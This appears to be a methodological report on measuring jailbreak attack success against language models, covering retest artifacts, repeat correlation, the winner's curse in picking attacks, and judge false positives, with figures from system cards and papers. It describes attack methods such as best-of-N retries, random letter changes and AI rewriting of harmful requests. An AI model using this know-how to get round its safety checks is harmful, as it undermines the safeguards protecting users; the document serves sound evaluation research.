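Even with the artifact removed, a result from selected prompts may not hold for all prompts. The defence in the table does cut the success rate by 25 points on prompts that succeeded once, but over all 1,000 prompts it cuts the rate by only 12.5 points, from 25% to 12.5%. The cut is larger on the selected prompts because they tend to succeed more often without the defence, so the defence has more successes to prevent. The attack's gain varies less, at 41.7 points on the failed prompts and 37.5 points overall.

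A team that tested only the 250 successful prompts couldn't work out the overall reduction of 12.5 points from its own data. The defence might block a phrase found only in those prompts and do nothing for the other 750, which would make the overall reduction 6.3 points. Or it might stop every success among the other 750, which would make it 18.8 points. Both possibilities fit the 25-point reduction among the tested prompts, even assuming the defence never makes a prompt more likely to succeed. Testing a random sample of the discarded prompts would narrow the range. The team could then average the effects in the two groups, giving the discarded prompts three times the weight.

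### The selected test sets in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes three test sets made up of prompts chosen for past failures. The Production Benchmarks, mentioned earlier, are built around cases that existing models handled badly. A fairness test uses prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often showed bias. A factuality test uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors.

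OpenAI gives its usual warning that the benchmark error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.5 produced disallowed content in 17.8% of the harassment cases, while a separate estimate from ordinary conversations put the figure at about 0.056% of turns, roughly 300 times lower.

The older test left almost no room to measure progress, which was a good reason to choose hard cases. When OpenAI introduced the benchmarks in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its new agent scored 100% in six of the older test's eight categories. The blogger thezvi approved of the harder set for this reason in *GPT 5.5*.

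The choice of prompts may also have biased that first comparison. The agent and OpenAI's earlier o3 model performed equally well on the older test, but the agent beat o3 in all 11 categories on the new one, by an average of 7.7 points. If o3's failures were used to choose the new prompts, some of that lead would have appeared even if the two models were equally safe. The agent may also have been safer in ways that the older test was too easy to detect.

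The GPT-5.5 card gives these scores for the benchmarks, as the percentage of responses that did not contain disallowed content:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
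| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |

GPT-5.1 has the lowest score in seven of the nine categories. It came out in November 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced the benchmarks, so its failures can't have shaped the original set. But the categories have changed since then, and OpenAI may have added newer cases. If some of those were chosen because GPT-5.1 failed them, part of the improvement in GPT-5.2 is an artifact of selection. OpenAI doesn't identify the "existing models" or say whether one bad response was enough to include a case, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much this selection lowers a model's score.

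The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is easier to interpret because the newer model did slightly worse, scoring lower in six categories and higher in three. OpenAI considers the models on par, since most of the declines are not statistically significant, and thezvi agrees. Choosing cases that GPT-5.4 or earlier models failed would normally favor GPT-5.5, so this selection probably doesn't explain the declines. It could do so only if GPT-5.5 shares more weaknesses than GPT-5.4 does with the models that supplied the cases.

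Other explanations are more likely for the two largest drops. OpenAI traced the hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow, so the judge wrongly counted the responses as violations. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, four of which GPT-5.5 would have failed. If GPT-5.4 passed all 53, an exact McNemar test gives *P* = 0.125, so the drop could be due to chance. The test is valid here because OpenAI ran both models on the same conversations and the selection did not fix either model's score in advance.

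Scores for the same model can change considerably between cards. OpenAI published new figures for GPT-5.5 in July 2026, alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol. The biggest changes were in tests that simulate long conversations with vulnerable users and measure the percentage of the model's messages that follow the safety policies:

| Test | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
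|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5 | 98.1 | 82.0 | 99.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.5 | 98.1 | 91.5 | 95.3 |
| Self-harm | 97.7 | 93.7 | 86.8 | 85.6 |

On mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-5.5 by 17 points using GPT-5.5's July score, but by only 1 point using its April score. In July, OpenAI also described these tests as built around cases that existing models handled badly, which the April card did not mention. Adding GPT-5.5's failures to the tests would lower its score in this way, but so would a stricter judge or a change to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI offers only a general caution that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. GPT-5.4's scores did not change, which suggests that OpenAI did not rerun the older models, so comparing GPT-5.4 with the July figures is unreliable.

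#### The fairness prompts

The fairness test uses more than 600 requests, such as a request for a fairy tale, from users with typically male or female names. GPT-4o judges whether the responses differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each result by ten. The published scores are 1.28% for GPT-5.1, 1.00% for GPT-5.2, 0.88% for GPT-5.4 and 1.12% for GPT-5.5, so the rates on the test itself were between about 9% and 13%.

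GPT-4o-mini was used to select the prompts and isn't one of the four models being compared, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the models' order, but it does affect the claim about ordinary use, because the right divisor may differ from model to model. Suppose GPT-4o-mini shows bias in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of the selected ones. A newer model that is equally biased in ordinary use, but whose bias rate rises only half as much on the selected prompts, would score 5.5%. Dividing by ten gives 0.55%, about half its true rate. Testing each model on a random sample of ordinary requests would show whether ten is the right divisor.

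#### The conversations that users flagged

OpenAI reports that on the flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The flagged conversations came from users of "prior models", which could include GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had been public for only seven weeks, though, so most of the flags may concern older models. If so, the selection gave neither model much of an advantage.

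A comparison with unflagged conversations would help to check this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a faster model, reports factuality on flagged conversations, on fact-heavy conversations representative of ordinary use, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The new model improved significantly on all three, especially on the difficult questions. If selection had produced most of the improvement, the flagged conversations should have improved the most.

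For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a measure of whether a model repeats the exact error that a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Selection would produce this pattern if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, because a model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than its successor is to make them. Training the new model on the flagged conversations could also produce this pattern.

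## How much results vary when the same prompt is run again

The size of the artifact depends on the repeat correlation ρ, which a team can measure only by running the same prompts more than once. The few red-team studies that have done this suggest that plain harmful requests usually get the same outcome again, while requests sent with an attack often don't.

### Estimating the repeat correlation from data

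Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a method that works for any set of yes-or-no results with the same number of runs per prompt. Let *R* be the number of runs and *p̂* the share of one prompt's runs that succeeded. The variance that comes from luck in a single run is

*W* = average over prompts of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *R*/(*R* − 1).

The observed rates *p̂* vary more from prompt to prompt than the true probabilities do, because each rate contains some luck. Removing that extra variation gives the variance of the true probabilities:

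*V* = (variance of *p̂* across prompts) − *W*/*R*.

The repeat correlation is then ρ = *V*/(*V* + *W*). In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts were each run twice. Of these, 625 failed both times, 125 succeeded both times and 250 succeeded once. This gives *W* = 0.125 and *V* = 0.0625, so ρ is 1/3, as before.

*W* also gives the size of the artifact. Dividing *W* by the share of prompts that fail in one run gives the rate at which those prompts succeed in the next run (0.125/0.75, or 16.7%). Dividing it by the share that succeed gives the rate at which those prompts fail in the next run (0.125/0.25, or 50%).

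A few runs are enough for a rough estimate of ρ. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs of half their test problems to predict ρ for the other half, the average error was about 0.1.

### Harmful requests with no attack added

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. An AI judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, a model's responses to the same request received more than one label for 24.9% of requests. If partial compliance counts as a success, 17.8% of requests both succeeded and failed at least once.

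Larsen doesn't report a repeat correlation, but the published averages are enough to calculate a range. About 17% of all responses were successes, and on average 3.2% of a request's responses went against its majority result. This puts ρ between about 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how those minority results were spread across requests. If a team kept the requests that a model refused once and sent them again unchanged, about 2% to 3% would succeed. If an attack then succeeded on 30% of those requests, the artifact share would be around 10%. A defence with no effect, tested on requests that had succeeded once, would appear to block 12% to 16% of them.

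These figures depend on the mix of requests. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the self-harm requests were. A test set with many borderline requests would therefore have a lower repeat correlation and a larger artifact.

Temperature can also change the artifact without changing the ASR. In the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, and raising the temperature changed the spread of success probabilities much more than it changed the average. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always work at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 might work 68% of the time and the 80 might work 8%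 of the time. The average is 20% at both temperatures, but if the refused requests were tried again, none would succeed at the low temperature and 12.8% would succeed at the higher one.

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a very large artifact if the second measurement allows many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment that sent 50 unchanged requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under a refusal-phrase check, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under an AI judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%.

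Those results also give a rough range for the success rate of a single attempt. Under the strictest judge, half the requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, which implies an average success rate of at least about 0.7% per attempt. None of the 50 single responses succeeded, so an average above 6% is unlikely. Retrying alone would therefore add at most a few percentage points for an attack that gets one attempt per request, but it could add 50 points for an attack that gets 100 attempts and is compared with a baseline of one.

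### Requests sent with an attack

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured the success rates of individual attack prompts by running 384 attacks 50 times each against an application built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 1. Many attacks had success rates near zero, and another group had noticeably higher rates. Freenor and colleagues describe the distribution's shape but don't give its variance, so ρ can't be calculated from their results.

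*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives enough detail for that calculation. Feng, Liu and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests for every combination of method and model. They fitted a beta distribution to the success probabilities for each of two judges. The table uses their fits for one judge, a classifier built for this set of requests. The rates and repeat correlations are new calculations from the fitted parameters, using the formulas given earlier.

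| Attack method | Target | Average success rate | ρ | Failures that succeed next time | Successes that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text written by a trained model | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 0.63 | 10.0% | 72.5% |
| Added text written by a trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 0.32 | 46.3% | 78.5% |
| Random changes to letters and capitals | GPT-4.1-mini | 14.7% | 0.28 | 10.5% | 39.0% |
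| Random changes to letters and capitals | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 0.06 | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Rewriting by an AI model | GPT-4.1-mini | 20.1% | 0.17 | 16.7% | 33.6% |
| Rewriting by an AI model | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 0.14 | 8.9% | 22.8% |

Most of these correlations are far below the 0.80 to 0.86 for plain requests. This distorts tests of defences the most. If a team collected the requests on which random text changes had succeeded once against Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested a defence that did nothing, the attack success rate would still fall from 100% to about 11%. In tests of attacks, the artifact ranges from 5 to 46 percentage points. It is largest where the original method already works well, because many of that method's failures are then due to chance.

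The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The last row of the table is one of the exceptions, so its figures are less reliable. Each attack method reworded the request on every attempt, so the values describe requests rather than exact prompts.

### Evidence from ordinary benchmarks

Studies outside red teaming have repeated far more questions on far more models. They measure whether answers are correct, not whether a model refuses, so their values of ρ may not carry over to attacks. However, correctness is usually easier to check than harmfulness.

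Zhou and colleagues gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, running each problem five times in each of two prompt styles, and checked the code with a website's official test suite. For the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. At the median, if problems were chosen because a model failed them once, their success rate on another run would be about a quarter of the way from zero to the average.

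In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked older and newer versions of two small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For single runs, ρ was between 0.74 and 0.96. Llama 3 answered 37.0% of the questions correctly and had a ρ of 0.78, so the earlier formula predicts that it would correctly answer 8.1% of the questions it missed if asked them again. Upgrading to Llama 3.1 improved accuracy by only 1.6 points over the full set, so a team that retested only the questions the old model missed could easily mistake luck for a large improvement.

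Cacioli mainly wanted to find out which questions had results that changed by more than chance would explain. The method comes from clinical psychology, where it separates patients who have really improved from those whose scores merely fluctuate. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, results improved reliably on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. The overall gain was small because these much larger changes mostly canceled out.

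Improvements were concentrated among questions that the old version usually got wrong. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly no more than 20% of the time, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Of the 187 that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. These counts leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Cacioli considers this pattern consistent with regression toward the middle of the accuracy range, but argues that regression doesn't fully explain it, because regression should affect all subjects alike. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics, whereas the newer Qwen model got worse in law. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model has more room to get worse in its strongest subjects.

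Luck in the first ten runs can explain very little of the pattern. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution with Llama 3's average and repeat correlation, a question that Llama 3 answered correctly once in ten tries should be answered correctly about 11% of the time in new tries. That is a rise of about 1 point, and Cacioli counted a change as reliable only if it was larger than about 17 points. Two other causes are probably more important. Questions near 0% have almost no room to get worse. The analysis also left out questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question Llama 3 never answered correctly stayed in only if Llama 3.1 answered it correctly at least once.

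Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a larger test on commercial models. They put 900 questions on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions.

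Xu and Wu used a permutation null to estimate how many changes chance alone would produce. For each question, they pooled the 100 results from two models, randomly assigned 50 to each model, and applied the same criteria. They did this 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question met the criteria. In the real data, 12% to 24% of questions met them, depending on the pair of models and the benchmark. Xu and Wu had chosen benchmarks with many questions of intermediate difficulty, so the share would probably be lower on easier or more familiar tests.

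On the olympiad problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5, doing reliably worse on 15% of them and better on 9%. If a team had kept only the problems that GPT-5.5 usually failed, it would have seen mostly the improvements. Rerunning GPT-5.5 on those problems would have confirmed that it really did fail them, but the team would have needed the full set to discover that the newer model was worse overall.

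### Setting the temperature to zero

A team might avoid all of this by setting the temperature to zero, which should bring ρ close to 1, but only if the model allows it. Xu and Wu note that none of their three GPT models accepts a temperature setting.

Setting the temperature to zero, where that option is available, reduces the variation considerably. In Larsen's study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label in five runs at temperature zero, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Larsen's averages imply that two runs of the same request disagreed about 4% of the time at temperature zero and about 10% of the time at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature zero matched the majority label from five runs on 98.7% of requests, so the artifact would be small for that model.

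Some of the remaining variation comes from the computers that run the model. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) keeps the prompts, model and sampling rules fixed and tests whether refusals change with the number or content of other requests processed in the same batch. The concern is with prompts near the boundary between refusing and answering. Further checks narrowed an initial sign of an effect to a claim about particular models, so batching may matter little for most models.

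The judge can also vary when the target doesn't. Larsen's judge for comparing the four models ran at its default temperature of 1. With the target at temperature zero, 81 requests to one Qwen model received mixed labels, and in at least nine of those cases all five responses were identical, so the judge alone caused the difference. *The Great Pretender* tested the judge's temperature directly. With the judge at temperature zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one made no difference to the ASR. With the judge at temperature 1, the share of prompts that passed all ten was 15 to 54 points lower. The test used few prompts, so the figures are rough, but fixing only the target's temperature clearly doesn't remove all the randomness.

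Selecting prompts at temperature zero may be repeatable, but it can still mislead if the later test uses a normal temperature. A prompt that always fails at temperature zero may succeed 20% of the time at 0.7, and those successes will look like an effect of the intervention. In Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, single runs at temperature zero showed no change on 42% of the questions that had changed reliably at 0.7. Of the questions on which the single runs did show a change, 25% had not changed reliably at 0.7. Some of this disagreement would remain even with unlimited runs, because the models behave differently at the two temperatures.

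### One exact wording or the request behind it

Temperature zero also doesn't remove the luck in how a request is worded. A team may get a refusal when a slightly different wording would have worked. This matters if the team claims that an attack makes the model comply with a certain request, because the original wording was one of many it could have used and failed partly by chance. It doesn't matter if the team claims only that one exact prompt now succeeds.

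The variance of a single result then has three parts: lasting differences between requests (*V*ᵣ), differences between wordings of the same request (*V*w) and luck from one run to the next (*W*). Their total is still μ(1 − μ). The repeat correlation takes two different values:

ρ for the same wording = (*V*ᵣ + *V*w) / (*V*ᵣ + *V*w + *W*)

ρ for a new wording = *V*ᵣ / (*V*ᵣ + *V*w + *W*)

The repeat correlation can't be higher for a new wording than for the same wording. Suppose the average success rate is 25% and the three parts of the variance are equal. The repeat correlation is then 2/3 for the same wording and 1/3 for a new one. If a team resends its refused prompts word for word, 8.3% will succeed. If it rewords them neutrally, 16.7% will. At temperature zero with a perfectly consistent judge, *W* (the variance between runs of the same wording) disappears, and the other two parts might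 each make up half of the total. In that case, none of the refused prompts would succeed when repeated exactly, but 12.5% would succeed after neutral rewording.

Many attacks work by rewriting the request, so they try a new wording even if their method of rewriting has no effect of its own. In the case of three equal parts, suppose such an attack succeeds on 30% of the refused requests. It appears to add 21.7 percentage points when compared with exact repeats, but only 13.3 when compared with neutral rewordings.

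The low correlations in Feng and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because every attempt used new wording, while Larsen repeated each request exactly. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and drew on the same collection of harmful requests, but Larsen also added no attack and used a different judge. Measuring the effect of wording alone would take several neutral versions of each request, each run several times.

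## Picking the strongest of many attacks, and the judge errors this collects

Red teams often try many attacks and report the one that worked best. Its measured success rate is usually too high, because the top-scoring attack tends to be lucky as well as strong. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

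Suppose a team tries 200 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. Any one attack has a 0.6% chance of succeeding six or more times, but with 200 attacks there is a 72% chance that at least one will. On average, the highest-scoring attack scores 59%. If the team ran that attack again, it would succeed about 20% of the time.

The bias grows with the number of attacks, because each one is another chance at an extreme score. More runs per attack reduce it, because luck averages out. The table shows the average score of the highest-scoring attack when every attack's true success rate is 20%.

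| Attacks tried | 10 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 26% |
| 200 | 59% | 32% |

Trying 20 times as many attacks nearly doubles the bias, while running each attack ten times as often cuts it to less than a third.

When a team selects by a threshold, such as keeping every prompt that failed once, the size of the bias doesn't depend on how many prompts it started with. In the earlier example, 16.7% of the refused prompts would succeed on the next attempt whether the team started with 1,000 prompts or 100,000. Keeping only refused prompts also makes the starting rate too low, whereas picking the best attack makes the final rate too high.

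A team can easily do both. Suppose it tries 20 useless attacks, once each, on all 750 refused prompts from the example. The best attack will score about 19%, with 16.7 points coming from regression to the mean and about 2 from the winner's curse. If the team saves money by using only 30 of the refused prompts, the best attack will score about 28%, with 11 points coming from the winner's curse.

### How much of the winner's lead is luck

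Real attacks differ in strength, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how large the other part is. They study AI systems that propose several changes to themselves, test each change and keep the best, but the same calculation applies to any choice among noisy scores:

average overstatement of the best candidate = (1 − *h*²)σκ.

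Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, which reflect both real differences and luck. If the true scores have standard deviation *s* and the luck in each score has standard deviation *e*, then σ² = *s*² + *e*². The share of this variance that comes from real differences is *h*² = *s*²/σ², which is the counterpart for candidates of the repeat correlation for prompts. κ is the average value of the largest draw when one number per candidate is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200.

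On average, the best candidate's measured score is σκ above the mean of all the candidates. A share *h*² of that lead is real and would remain in a new test, and the rest is the overstatement.

Suppose the 200 attacks still average 20%, but their true success rates now have a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten runs each, σ is about 16 points and *h*² is 0.4. The top-scoring attack scores about 63%, but its true rate is about 37%. With 100 runs each, *h*² rises to 0.87, and the top-scoring attack scores about 49% with a true rate of about 46%. The extra runs reduce the overstatement from 26 points to 4 and help the team pick a stronger attack.

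The model assumes normal distributions and a test set that played no part in earlier choices. It describes the best candidate before anyone decides whether to accept it. Accepting a change only if it beats the current version adds a threshold, which can bias even a single candidate's score. Hu and Tang give the example of a harmful change whose true effect is as large as the typical error in measuring it. If a lucky test result gets the change accepted, its measured effect is too high by about 1.5 times that error, on average.

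### Searching repeatedly on one test set

Automated searches usually make many such choices, and they often reuse the same test items for all of them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from how well the search's chosen candidate will perform, on average, on new items. The winning score shows the first, but people who deploy the result usually need to know the second.

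Hu and Tang measured the gap between the two in a study whose design they fixed in advance. Small open models from the Qwen family improved their own instructions for sorting questions and bank customers' messages, and for solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items that the search had never used.

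With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the message-sorting task, the score on 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

Error from lucky scores accumulated over the first few rounds. With 16 items, the first accepted change overstated its gain by about 9 points, close to the model's average prediction. After 11 to 20 rounds, the instruction's score was about 14 points too high, even after subtracting the error in the starting instruction's score. Later changes added less error than the formula predicts. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky score makes the current instruction harder to beat, which would block some false improvements and perhaps some real ones.

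Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting changes: a significance test, a rule that picked the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, and a threshold based on the results of a pilot study. None did better over a full run than keeping the highest score. With 16 items, the confirmation rule ended 1.6 points lower on average and the pilot-based threshold 2.1 points lower, though either difference could be due to chance. The significance test did much worse at sorting questions, losing 7 points of held-out gain with one model and 12 with another. With so few items, a strict rule rejects many real improvements.

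Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2, two tools that search for better prompts. With 16 validation items, the scores GEPA uses internally to choose a program indicated a gain of 38.8 points on sorting questions, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On the mathematics problems, the scores indicated a gain of 6.2 points for a program that had become 0.9 points worse. The paper that introduced GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so its published gains don't have this bias.

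Using more items doesn't always produce a better result, because it leaves less of the budget for searching. In Hu and Tang's main study, the larger set improved held-out gains on sorting questions but not on mathematics. In GEPA, the larger set made no detectable difference to the held-out gains, but it made the reported gains much more accurate.

### Rankings of AI models

A public leaderboard also picks a winner from many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the winner's score on 14 benchmarks, including tests of programming, customer service and instruction following. They repeatedly sampled the tasks at random, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score in the sample with its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the top published scores were between 0.09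 and 3.86 points too high.

The largest correction was on a benchmark with 50 tasks and the smallest on one with 988. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and by 0.73 after. They estimate that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

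Even a small bias can matter when the leaders are close. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for the lead with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated the leaders' expected score at 78.3%, a correction of 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. Xu and colleagues' method placed 13 of the 173 systems in the leading group.

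### How far these results apply to red teaming

Hu and Tang studied prompt optimization, and Xu and colleagues studied rankings on ordinary benchmarks. Neither study measured attack success. The statistical reasoning still applies because a red team also picks the highest of several noisy scores, but the size of the bias may differ.

Red teams' scores will often be noisier than Hu and Tang's. Hu and Tang set their models to choose the most likely words and graded the answers by fixed rules, so most of the luck came from which items happened to be in the test. Red teams face the same luck in their choice of requests, and their scores also vary with the target's responses and the judge's verdicts. Hu and Tang expect variation in the responses to make the winner's curse worse if it affects each candidate separately. The leaderboard estimates leave out any variation from generating new responses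 or rerunning the judges.

On the other hand, attacks may differ more than the candidates in these studies do. Many of the prompts that Freenor and colleagues tested almost never worked, while others worked noticeably more often. Larger real differences make *h*² higher and the overstatement smaller. Picking the best of hundreds of small variations on one attack also causes less overstatement than picking the best of hundreds of unrelated attacks. The variants tend to succeed on the same requests, and luck that they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

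*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on 50 requests for each of three models, and under its AI judge their average success rates ranged from 2.7% to 52.7%. If eight attacks all had a true rate of 30% and the team tried each once per request on 50 requests, the best would score about 39% on average, or less if the same requests were hard for all of them. Luck of that size couldn't produce a 50-point spread, but it could easily change the order of attacks with similar scores. The winner's curse is therefore a minor problem for a large benchmark of very different attacks, but a major one when a search tries hundreds of similar prompts a few times each and reports the winner's score from the search itself.

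*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) considers the objection that researchers should report the best score because a real attacker would use the strongest version of an attack. It accepts that the best score correctly describes the strongest configuration tested, but recommends also reporting the spread across configurations. Different versions may succeed on different requests, so an attacker who uses all of them may reach more goals than one who uses only the best. This is a good reason to report success over several attempts, provided the number of attempts is clear. The best score is still not a fair prediction of how the winning version will do next time.

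### How false positives accumulate

In the examples so far, the judge is always right. In practice, an attack can also score highest because the judge mistakes harmless responses to it for successes. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attack will favor those mistakes as much as real successes.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If a team collects 100 harmless responses to one request and counts the request as broken when any of them is flagged, the chance of a false success is

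1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

This assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the judge flagged every response to 1% of the requests and none to the others, only 1% of requests would appear broken, no matter how many responses the team collected. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, so a low error rate per response doesn't show how often a long search will end in a false success.

The judge's error rate can also vary from one attack to another. Suppose a team has 100 attacks that all truly succeed 20% of the time, and a judge that catches every success. For 90 of the attacks, the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses. The other ten tend to produce garbled text, and the judge wrongly flags 30% of their harmless responses. The 90 attacks will score about 21% and the other ten about 44%. If the team runs each attack many times, one of the ten is almost sure to score highest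 even though it works no better than the rest, and more runs make this result more likely.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that the same problem affects comparisons between models, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of the attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless responses on the first system, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% on the second. They cite a report that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

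### The share of flagged successes that are real

The share of flagged responses that are truly harmful depends on how often attacks succeed as well as on the judge. Let α be the share of responses that are truly successful, *t* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share α*t* of all responses correctly and (1 − α)*f* wrongly, so

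share of flagged responses that are real = α*t* / (α*t* + (1 − α)*f*).

A judge's flags become less reliable as models become safer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of responses are harmful, 91% of its flags are correct. That falls to 48% if 1% are harmful, and to 8% if 0.1% are.

Simple judges do much worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. Many tools come with judges that look for certain words. The paper estimates that these judges catch about 90% of successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 10% of responses were harmful, three out of four flags would be wrong.

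*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports real error counts for eight automated judges. The researchers gave each judge the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of the responses as successes. The table shows five of the judges, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Successes found, of 48 | False positives | Flags that were correct |
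|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 39 | 8 | 83% |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless responses. Nearly a third of its flags were still wrong, because harmless responses outnumbered successes by about 20 to one.

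Overall accuracy hides this problem. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the human labels on 92% of all responses, but on only about a third of the 112 that the judges disagreed about. Those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes, so they largely determined the attack success rates.

### Human checks of automated judges

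*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on a larger set of human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and kept only the responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated those responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers then tested four other automated judges on a sample of 2,746 responses, half of which were harmful according to the human ratings.

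On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time on this balanced sample. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a response counted as harmful didn't help much.

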